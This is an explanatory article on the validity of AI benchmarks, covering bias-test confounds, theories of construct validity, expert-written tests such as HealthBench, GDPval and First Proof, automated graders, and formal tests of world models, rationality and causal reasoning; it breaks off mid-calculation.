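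Evaluators can estimate the effects of irrelevant factors if they know which ones to look for. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) does this for translated safety tests. Its statistical model separates a system's general safety from the difficulty of the prompt, the effect of the language, and any extra difficulty that a particular prompt has in a particular language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in that extra difficulty, but the method did expose some severe mistranslations, which designers could then correct.

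### How BBQ can reward the wrong skill

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, contains multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The options are Maria, John and "not answerable", which is correct because the text contains no information about strength. A model may pick John because it relies on a stereotype about men, or because it failed to detect that the question has no answer.

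According to TecnoAndroid, Koyejo considers this logic deeply flawed. A model passes if it spots the trick and fails if it doesn't, whether or not it is biased.

Suppose a model identifies a question as unanswerable with probability *s*. Otherwise it picks one of the two people in the question, choosing the stereotypical one with probability *b*, which is 0.5 for an unbiased model. The test marks the model correct only when it identifies the question as unanswerable, so its expected accuracy is *s*, regardless of *b*.

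| | Notices the trick (*s*) | Picks the stereotype when guessing (*b*) | Accuracy | Stereotypical answers | Opposite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, careful model | 0.95 | 0.9 | 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Unbiased, careless model | 0.70 | 0.5 | 70% | 15% | 15% |

The biased model scores much higher. Its bias shows up only in the direction of its mistakes, nine-tenths of which follow the stereotype. In practice the two probabilities may be linked, since a strong stereotype could stop a model from noticing that information is missing. Accuracy would then partly reflect bias, but it would still reflect reading and reasoning too.

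Results from real models fit this explanation. In Desai and colleagues' study, the average correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). As a control, they ran the same check on OR-Bench, a test of wrongly refusing harmless requests, and it clearly correlated more with other tests of that kind than with reasoning tests. Ai2's correlation of 0.85 between BBQ and general reasoning strengthens the case because it comes from a different collection of models and benchmarks.

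BBQ also has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result reported for the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. A model's accuracy on BBQ could rise entirely because it reads better, even if it is no less biased.

In the fairness test DecodingTrust-Fair, models use details that include race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They lose marks if their predictions differ between groups, so a model that knows more about real income inequality may score worse. Results on this test correlated more closely with results on knowledge benchmarks than with results on bias benchmarks.

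### Three accounts of validity

Correlations can show that a test has the wrong label, but theorists disagree about what makes a label correct. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three answers. To see how they differ, suppose a company publishes 500 logic puzzles as a test of reasoning.

Cronbach and Meehl, who introduced construct validity, held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network" of lawlike relations to other constructs and to things we can observe. On this view, a company that wants to test reasoning should start with a theory of it. The theory might be that reasoning includes deduction, finding patterns and planning, that it rises with working memory, and that it is unrelated to emotional intelligence. The company would then write tests for each part and check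 whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts. Puzzles that need only deduction would not be enough, however well made, because they don't test finding patterns or planning.

Under Messick's account, which Michael Kane later refined, each interpretation or use of the scores needs its own justification. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write Kane's version as

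*M* ∧ *A* → *I*

where *M* is the measurement, *A* is a set of assumptions, and *I* is the conclusion that someone wants to draw. Suppose a law firm wants to use the puzzle scores to choose a model for reviewing contracts. It would have to assume that the 500 puzzles are a fair sample of such puzzles, and that models which do well on them also do well on contracts. It would need evidence for each assumption, and would have to narrow its conclusion wherever the evidence ran out. Messick would also have the firm consider the consequences of using the scores.

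Borsboom's causal account is the most demanding, because the company would have to show that real differences in reasoning cause the differences in puzzle scores. Good evidence might come from an experiment in which researchers weaken the mechanism responsible for reasoning and the puzzle scores fall. Nobody can yet run that experiment for reasoning as a whole. According to Freiesleben, researchers who study the insides of language models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a particular landmark.

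*Measurement to Meaning* turns the second account into a procedure for AI, in which the evidence needed depends on how far the claim goes beyond the test. GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An evaluator who claims that a model can answer other questions of this kind mainly has to show that GPQA covers the subject matter well and that the result holds in other settings. Claiming that GPQA scores predict results in a PhD qualifying exam also requires evidence that the two sets of results correlate, but not a theory of reasoning. The evaluator needs such a theory, along with convergent and discriminant evidence, when the claim is about general reasoning.

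The framework also covers the consequences of using a test, which can be serious. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and so face stricter rules. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reduces the procedure for policymakers to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

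### Which account suits language models?

Freiesleben argues that the network account is the best choice for current research on language models. The causal account requires us to believe that a model has reasoning as an inner attribute, which is hard to defend when all we have is its behaviour. The account of Messick and Kane avoids that problem but does little to explain what "reasoning" means. A network gives the word a meaning without requiring us to settle what exists inside the model.

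Researchers at the Stanford AIMS Lab write that the field is still debating what "reasoning" means for AI, and that without a clear definition there is nothing to check a test's validity against. An evaluator who wants to make claims about reasoning has to first define what it includes and how it differs from, say, knowledge.

Freiesleben also argues that networks are more practical for AI than for people, because it is easy to run many tests on the same model. Desai and colleagues' study supports this: it took about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips, whereas few people would sit 56 tests. But there are far fewer models than people, and psychologists can recruit thousands of participants, as in Treutlein's study of 5,010 pupils. With 53 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.27 to 0.68. Many of the real models are related,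 so the uncertainty is greater. A network that predicts only that two things should correlate is hard to test with so little data.

It is also unclear where the network should come from. Freiesleben suggests starting with an established theory of human abilities, so that "reasoning" keeps its ordinary meaning, and revising it if models turn out to differ. They may well differ, since Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes AI that can solve a complex differential equation yet insist that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. When scores don't fit the network, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. That is reasonable given the state of benchmarks, but it could keep a bad theory in use indefinitely. Researchers could reduce this risk by saying in advance which results would make them change the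 theory.

Borsboom objects that correlations, however large, are not enough to make a test valid. The computing power used to train a model would probably correlate with its scores for reasoning, knowledge and working memory, but it isn't a capability. Freiesleben replies that if a real attribute does cause the scores, the expected correlations should at least be there, so checking for them is a necessary step. Checking the network can therefore help rule out invalid tests, but it can't establish whether the attribute causes the scores. Language models may eventually suit Borsboom's account better than people do, because researchers can copy a model, change one part and rerun the same test.

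The accounts also conflict less than the argument implies. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", which is close to Kane's position. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat Kane's approach as compatible with Borsboom's and use it to judge what ImageNet results show about progress in image recognition. Freiesleben's case for networks is therefore strongest when someone wants to call a score "reasoning". The law firm may not need that label. If puzzle scores reliably predicted which models review contracts well, the firm could use them without a theory of reasoning, as long as it kept checking that the prediction held for new models.

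## How does expert knowledge become a test?

Even a law firm that only wants accurate predictions needs lawyers to decide what a good contract review is. Evaluators also depend on doctors, virologists and mathematicians, who can often recognize good work but may never have had to write down what makes it good.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe four levels, from a vague idea to a number. They adapt the scheme from social science, where researchers have long measured contested concepts like democracy. The first level is the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word. The second is an explicit definition, which states one chosen meaning and specifies which observable things count. The third is the instrument, meaning the marking guide, scoring rules and anything else evaluators use to get a result, and the fourth is the measurement itself.

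Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI assistant "gives safe advice on urgent symptoms". The table uses invented details to show what that phrase becomes at each of the four levels.

| Level | In this example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | "Safe advice on urgent symptoms", which could mean never missing an emergency, never alarming a healthy person, or refusing to advise at all |
| Explicit definition | Five qualities of a reply to an adult who describes new symptoms in a text chat, and a rule for combining them |
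| Instrument | 200 conversations by emergency doctors (100 emergencies and 100 harmless cases that look similar), a marking guide, and two doctors to mark each reply |
| Measurement | The assistant recommends fast enough care in 94 of 100 emergencies, and an ambulance in 30 of 100 harmless cases |

Most of the thinking goes into the definition. A clinician would probably want to separate at least these five qualities:

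1. The assistant notices warning signs, including ones the patient mentions in passing.
2. It asks for missing information when the answer could change the advice.
3. It recommends the right speed of care, from an ambulance to waiting a few days.
4. It avoids instructions that could do harm in the meantime.
5. It puts all this in words that a frightened person can follow.

An assistant can be good at one of these and bad at another. It might list the signs of a stroke correctly when asked, yet never ask a dizzy person whether their speech is slurred. The hospital also has to decide how to combine the marks. It might rate any reply that recommends too little care as unsafe, whatever its other marks, so that clear writing can't make up for a missed heart attack. The test also needs harmless cases, because an assistant that sends everybody to hospital would get full marks on a test of only emergencies.

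Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to separate arguments about the definition from arguments about the instrument. A nurse might object to the definition because it ignores whether the patient is alone, or to the instrument because its marking guide accepts "see a doctor" when the patient needs an ambulance. People with no technical training can join the argument about the definition, provided someone has written it down.

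According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad background concept to a measurement instrument without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known tests of stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. Careful statistics can't fix this afterwards. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Rigor in AI* that a poor choice of construct lowers the chances of measuring it well.

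Some evaluators object that they already think about their assumptions, or that they have no time to consult anyone. Wallach and colleagues reply that people who have thought about their assumptions should find it easy to write them down. They consider consultation optional but recommend it for concepts closely tied to people and society, especially when the stakes are high.

### From a definition to questions

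Once a capability is defined, a designer still needs test items that show whether a model has it. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), short for evidence-centered benchmark design, adapts a method from educational testing for this. The designer starts from the intended use of the results, then works out what behaviour would be evidence of the capability and which items would bring out that behaviour.

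The hospital would learn little from an item about crushing chest pain that spreads down the left arm, since almost any assistant will recognise a heart attack. In a better item, someone might ask for stretches for a sore jaw and mention that they feel sweaty and breathless. An assistant without the capability would describe some stretches, while one with it would instead ask about the other symptoms or tell the person to call for help.

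Many published test items fail to separate competent test-takers from incompetent ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit of agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks.

Liu and colleagues divide the design into five modules:

- **Capability:** what the benchmark measures, and how that serves the intended use.
- **Content:** the pool of possible items.
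- **Adaptation:** the instructions and examples that each model receives.
- **Assembly:** the choice of items from the pool.
- **Evidence:** how to mark each response, and how to combine the marks.

For each module, designers have to describe their choices, justify them, and support the justification with evidence. Assembly is easy to neglect. If only six of the hospital's 200 conversations require the assistant to ask for missing information, a success rate of 50% on those six has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. That is too imprecise for the hospital to report separately how well the assistant asks for missing information, however good the other 194 conversations were.

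Liu and colleagues applied the method to three benchmarks and found that designers described their choices more often than they justified them. HELM, for instance, reused a set of ordinary yes/no questions from real users to measure social bias, among other things, without explaining why those questions would reveal bias. SuperGLUE treated causal reasoning as part of "general language understanding" but did not explain the connection. Liu and colleagues reviewed only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so they could have missed explanations published elsewhere.

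Experts can do several jobs in this process, and the best person for one may be a poor choice for another. Senior emergency doctors could define safe advice, but staff who answer a hospital's phones may write more realistic items because they hear how patients describe their symptoms. Other experts can rate each item's difficulty, or how much of a given capability it requires. Somebody also has to write the rubric, which lists what earns or loses marks, and somebody has to grade the replies. The graders may not need to be doctors if the rubric is precise enough.

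### Three tests that rely on experts

HealthBench uses experts mainly to write rubrics. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries helped build the benchmark. It contains 5,000 health conversations under seven themes, and physicians wrote the criteria for judging the replies along five axes. The best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but performance fell by a third in the worst cases. Models remained unreliable in emergencies and at seeking missing context, two of the things our hospital would care about most. These findings concern models from 2025 and earlier, but they show why a medical test should report its worst results as well as its average.

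Experts wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test to be hard to answer from published sources. The questions cover laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot failed experiments, knowledge that could help with legitimate or harmful work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the 107 of the test's 279 questions that do not need images. Experts scored 21.1% on these questions, and Beam was among the highest-scoring models.

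An expert score that low may mean that the questions test knowledge few virologists share, or that some of the official answers are wrong. The score alone isn't enough to tell which, so it matters that virologists reviewed the questions as well as writing them. If other specialists accept the official answer once they see the reasoning behind it, the question is probably just hard.

Beating the experts on this test would not show that a model could help someone build a weapon. The questions exclude explicitly hazardous material, and the report says they measure knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The report also describes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for which biosecurity experts chose pathogens with potential use as weapons. Choosing them requires a different kind of expert, because a virologist may know which questions are hard but not which pathogens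 worry a government.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses professionals both to write tasks and to judge the results. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. One accounting task concerns the profits and losses of a music tour. Graders from the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and explain their preference in writing. *GDPval* reported that the best models' work was approaching the professionals' in quality.

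Results from comparisons like these depend on how evaluators count ties. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval tasks to study the value of AI work per unit of energy, counts wins and ties as successes. A model whose work always tied with the professional's would therefore score 100%, but it would score zero if only wins counted.

### When experts disagree or can't explain

Two doctors who mark the same reply differently may have different ideas of safety, or may have read the marking guide differently. If their ideas of safety differ, the hospital can choose one definition or report results under both. If they read the guide differently, the hospital can rewrite it, add examples and counterexamples, and try again. Wallach and colleagues recommend pilot studies to find such ambiguities, and expect designers to revise the definition when marking proves impractical.

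Agreement needs a correction for luck, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two graders, is

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is how often they agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two doctors agree on 72% of replies. If each passes half the replies, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.44. If each passes 80%, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is only about 0.12, even though the doctors agree equally often.

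Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. He picked the papers to illustrate common problems, so the share across the field could be quite different. For Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also works with more than two graders or with missing marks, he proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for deployment decisions. These thresholds are conventions, and even perfect agreement would show only that the marks are reliable, not that they are valid.

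Tacit expertise is harder to turn into a test. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why, but a rubric can include only what someone has put into words. GDPval gets around this by having graders choose the piece of work they prefer before they explain why. However, a preference alone may rest on something irrelevant. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks but 48% on PowerPoint presentations. Attractive slides may have swayed the graders, but the tasks differed as well as the formats. Evaluators could check by showing graders the same content in a plainer layout.

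### Automated graders

Expert time is expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models to grade answers. *GDPval* came with an automated grader. *Joules-to-GDP* used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as its judge and compared it with two other models. Any two of the three agreed 72% to 77% of the time. Gemini agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 84%.

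Even random marking errors distort the results. Suppose a judge is right 72% of the time and errs equally often in both directions. A model that really wins or ties 90% of its comparisons would score 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.28, or about 68%, while one that really wins or ties 50% would still score 50%. The true gap of 40 points would appear to be about 18.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rate can correct for it, but 32 comparisons are far too few to estimate that rate precisely. It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the judge's errors, since human experts would not always agree with each other either. Systematic errors, such as a bias toward long answers, are worse because more comparisons won't remove them.

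It makes sense for experts to mark a random sample large enough to estimate the judge's errors separately for each model and type of task, and for the judge to mark the rest. This works only if the experts' own marks are trustworthy.

### Judging research mathematics

The First Proof project, which a group of mathematicians started in early 2026, tests how far that trust extends. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from the group's own research. The group had answered them but not yet published the answers, which made it harder for a model to succeed merely by finding an answer online. Experts have to read each proof, because a question may have several valid ones. Some other tests avoid human graders by asking for a number or formula that software can check. The group declined to call the first ten questions a benchmark, partly because there were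 so few and it had no formal grading scheme.

Grading was hard even for specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company initially thought its model had probably solved the second problem, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google DeepMind's system appeared to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one of them. The models' proofs could contain a serious mistake deep in a tedious calculation, or cite a real theorem as if it were stronger than it is.

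For the second round, in June, the organisers recruited 30 referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how two or three referees read each of 39 anonymous solutions and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. Only the top two grades counted as a pass. Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began, so the organisers told them to ask whether they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to fix the problem without anyone checking the correction. This gave different referees a common way to make a vague professional judgement.

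At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The referees sometimes disagreed, but not always in ways that affected whether a solution passed. On one solution to the first problem, they were split between flawless and minor revisions, both passes. On a solution to the eighth, they debated between major revisions and rejection, both fails. That solution relied on a claim wrongly described as being in the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

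Each author had also written down in advance what was new about the human proof and how hard it was to find, which helps show what a pass is evidence of. Richard Schwartz, for example, set a variation on a theorem he had proved about paper Möbius bands. He expected a successful system either to invent its own proof or to recognise that his was relevant and translate it. All three systems that passed translated his proof. That takes real mathematical skill, but it is weaker evidence of invention than one system's pass on the fifth problem, which used a novel argument to establish a stronger intermediate result than the authors' own.

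None of those three properly credited Schwartz for the part they took from him. One followed his paper almost line by line in places without citing it, which would probably have got a human author rejected. It passed because the grades prioritized correctness. In the third round, in October, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, much as our hospital would separate the parts of safe advice. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

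The table gives the October results. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists all five scores.

| System | Built on | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and other models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | (tested directly) | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
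| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Correctness ran from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer, to discourage systems from submitting wrong proofs. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, guessing would raise the expected score only when a guess had a more than 50% chance of being right. Siege submitted nothing on five problems, so its score of three reflects its choices about when to answer as well as its mathematical ability. Nobody knows how it would have done on those five.

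These results partly address the worry that experts can't judge work beyond their own level. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and the referees could confirm arguments that the authors had not thought of. A computer can also check a proof written in a formal language, though people still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question. Most fields lack such a check, so evaluators of a business strategy or a treatment plan may have to wait and see how it turns out.

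The more immediate limit is the supply of questions and experts. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and each answer takes up several specialists' time. *Continual Graph Memory* tested another system on the October problems and had a language model compare its results with the published answers. This takes far less of specialists' time, but it checks only whether the system reached the right conclusion, not whether its proof works.

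### Marks without a scale

ProofCouncil passed six problems in June and nine in October. It would probably have passed a seventh in June without a technical fault. It almost certainly improved, since it could also use newer models in October. But the two rounds had no problems in common, so the counts don't show how much of the rise came from better mathematics and how much from easier problems. Ten problems are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of such problems, Astra's seven out of ten would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

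Experts' estimates of difficulty depend on what they imagine the solver knows. The first problem in June took its authors several days to solve, but a referee thought that someone who knew certain earlier papers well could do it in a few hours. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof to solve his problem fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know it might need years. Neither estimate measures how hard the problem is for a language model, which may have read all the papers.

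Experts also can't settle by discussion how many abilities a test measures. Doctors have good reasons to distinguish noticing warning signs from recommending how soon a patient should get care. But if every assistant that did well on one also did well on the other, a single number would predict its replies about as well as two. Assistants that are better at noticing warning signs might instead be worse at recommending how soon to get care, because they send more healthy people to hospital. To find out, someone has to state how the abilities produce the marks, precisely enough that the marks could prove the statement wrong.

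## What does a mathematical model of a capability add?

For some capabilities, people have already worked out exactly what they require. Knowing a city's streets, for example, requires knowing that if two routes end at the same corner, the same turns are legal afterwards. An evaluator can therefore give a system two such routes and check whether it accepts the same turns after both. A system can fail this check even if nearly every turn it suggests is legal.

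One kind of formal model is a mathematical definition of a capability, and another is a statistical model of how abilities produce test answers. To build a test from such a definition, researchers start with a theory of the domain, derive something that any system with the capability must do, and turn that into a score.

| Property | Theory | What having it implies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing a street map | Finite automata | Routes to the same place allow the same onward routes | How consistently a model accepts onward routes |
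| Economic rationality | Utility theory | Preferences never run in a circle | Right answers on each principle of choice |
| Causal reasoning | Causal graphs | Observing a difference is not the same as causing one | Right answers to questions with computable answers |
| Goal-directedness | Expected returns | A system does as well as its skills allow | Actual result compared with the result its skills predict |

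### A taxi and a street map

A *world model* is a system's internal picture of whatever produces its data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that predicts a taxi's turns has learned the street map. They treated the map as a finite automaton, which is a list of states, a list of moves, and a rule that gives the next state for each legal move. Here, the state is the taxi's current junction.

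| Junction | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A | East to B |
| B | East to C |
| C | West to B, or north on a loop road to A |

A taxi that starts at A can reach B by going "east" or by going "east, east, west". A driver who knows the town would accept the same directions after either route. If a model accepts "east, north" after the short route but not after the long one, it fails to treat the two routes as leading to the same place. The *compression* score measures how often a model avoids this mistake.

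A model can also confuse two different places. East is the only legal move from both A and B, so a model that mixes them up will still suggest a legal next move. But from B the taxi can go "east, west" or "east, north", while from A it can only go "east, east". *Distinction recall* is the share of such distinguishing continuations that a model accepts in the right place and rejects in the wrong one. If it accepts "east, north" only at B but accepts "east, west" at both places, its recall for B against A is one half. *Distinction precision* is the share of the model's distinctions between two places that match a real difference.

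In the 1950s John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that, in an automaton with no duplicate states, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. Vafa and colleagues could therefore test for a map by comparing continuations, without looking inside the model.

Checking only whether the next move is legal can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs until all seven columns are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Because the program keeps no record of the board, it can't tell one position from another, and its distinction recall is zero.

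For the experiment, they trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections, using a different kind of route for each model.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes after random changes to street lengths | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
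| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes was excellent by ordinary standards, since 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three-quarters of its turns replaced. The new scores had distinguished the fragile models from the sturdier one, which the next-turn test could not do.

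Language models showed a similar gap on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored only 0.21 for compression. When two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set. The highest compression score among the eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, was 0.53.

### The map inside the taxi model

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map.

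Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and found a good map. They could use this activity to work out which intersection comes next for 89% of legal moves at intersections they had held back. The model also used its record of the taxi's location. When they changed that record to a different intersection next to the destination, the model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections.

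The model failed because it sometimes lost track of its position on the map, especially late in a long route when the destination was still far away. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test and found that the model had correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed. Moving the destination further away, which made the continuations longer, cut the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17. Strengthening the model's internal signal for its true position raised the score on the original test from 0.52 to 0.69.

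So the compression test correctly detected that the model's routes were inconsistent, but this didn't show that its map was bad, because a low compression score can also come from using a good map unreliably. The original conclusion is better supported for the two models trained on shortest routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could recover the next intersection for only 24% and 12% of moves.

Others have tried to improve the score through training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn, and reported a compression score of 0.71. Beckmann and colleagues compared two equally large models and found a much smaller benefit, with scores of 0.56 with the extra training and 0.52 without it, although the training did improve the internal record of streets.

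### Orbits without gravity

People who understand a subject can usually generalise correctly from a few new examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this into another test for world models. They train a model on a small amount of new data in which the answers depend only on the true state. A model with the right world model should then give the same answer in any two situations that share a state, and usually different answers in situations that don't. The second condition is needed because a model that always gave the same answer would meet the first.

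In their main example, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets' positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law is

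*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was the cosine of a cosine of a mass and ignored distance altogether. When Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that knew the true states, it recovered Newton's law every time. The transformer had learned to predict orbits very accurately without learning a law that it could apply to forces.

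For each of five solar systems, the researchers also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 observations of planets' positions, along with the forces for ten of those observations. Most of the models' predictions of the remaining forces were poor. The trial was small and used models from 2025. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces, so the trial tested whether the models would recognise gravity without a hint.

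*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the main result to the setup, in which the transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels and had to learn which labels were close together in space. The paper found that transformers need certain built-in assumptions, including the smoothness of space, to learn Newton's mechanics, and that the length of the history they are given also affects which world model they learn. The failure is therefore evidence about that way of training a transformer, and doesn't show that transformers in general can't learn physics from orbits.

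### Economic rationality

Accuracy is hard to define when the question is which of two laptops to buy, since reasonable buyers disagree. But there are still rules about which combinations of choices make sense. Suppose a purchasing assistant prefers laptop A to B, B to C, and C to A. To represent these preferences with numbers for how much it values each laptop, we would need

*u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A)

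which is impossible. The assistant could also lose money. If it owns A and will pay $10 for each improvement, a seller can swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. The assistant ends up with the same laptop and $30 less, although each choice looked reasonable on its own.

Economists call the rule against such cycles *transitivity*. It is one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An agent that satisfies these axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) draws on the axioms and related work in economics to define 64 "elements of rationality", which range from arithmetic and transitivity to ignoring sunk costs, choosing strategies in games and running auctions. Raman and colleagues wrote question templates for 49 of the elements and used GPT-4 Turbo to turn them into 24,500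 multiple-choice questions. Two people checked a tenth of the questions and judged 98.5% of those valid.

Each STEER question has one right answer, so a question about transitivity can test whether a model knows what consistency requires, but not whether its own preferences are consistent. To test that, a tester would have to ask for its preferences in separate questions and look for cycles. This would take many questions, because an agent that chooses at random can easily avoid a cycle among three options. Its choices between each pair form one of eight equally likely patterns, and only two are cycles, so it passes 75% of the time. It would pass all of ten separate sets of three only about 6% of the time.

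STEER users choose the elements, subject areas, difficulty and scoring method for their report card. One scoring method gives each element its lowest score across subject areas instead of its average. Raman and colleagues provide no overall ranking, because users may want different things from a model. For example, an economist who simulates consumers may want a model with human biases.

The theory also specifies which skills depend on others, so evaluators can use it to check the tests themselves. In some games, players can find the outcome by repeatedly removing strategies that are never a best response. Raman and colleagues treated this skill as a prerequisite for finding a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. But models did better on the equilibrium questions than on the elimination questions, so Raman and colleagues concluded that their equilibrium test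 did not properly cover games that require this kind of elimination.

The best of the 14 models, GPT-4 Turbo, answered 64% of questions correctly. On the easiest questions it closed about three-quarters of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, but from the ninth of 13 difficulty grades upwards it did roughly as well as guessing. These results are from early 2024 and describe that generation of models.

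A bigger problem is that STEER's right answers sometimes assume more than the axioms do. STEER treats every extra dollar as equally valuable, so an agent should always take the option with the highest average payout. Suppose the choice is between a certain $50,000 and a 51% chance of $100,000. The gamble is worth $51,000 on average, so STEER's standard favours it. But many people value their first $50,000 more than their second. If the value of a sum is its square root, the certain $50,000 is worth about 224 and the gamble about 161. A person who takes the certain sum for this reason obeys every axiom but gets the question wrong by STEER's standard.

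Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is a convenient reference point and isn't right for every circumstance. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a wider definition that covers individual, interpersonal and societal rationality.

### Causal reasoning

Causal reasoning has a well-developed theory, largely due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He distinguishes three kinds of question, about association (do tutored pupils pass more often?), intervention (would tutoring more pupils help them pass?) and counterfactuals (would this pupil have passed without tutoring?). The answers to the first two can conflict. For example, if pupils who struggled last year are much more likely to get a tutor, tutored pupils could pass less often even though tutoring helps them.

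| Pupils | Share of school | Share who get tutoring | Pass with tutoring | Pass without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggled last year | 50% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Did not struggle | 50% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

Tutoring helps both groups by ten percentage points. But 80% of tutored pupils struggled last year, compared with 20% of the others, so the pass rates we would observe are

*P*(pass | tutored) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

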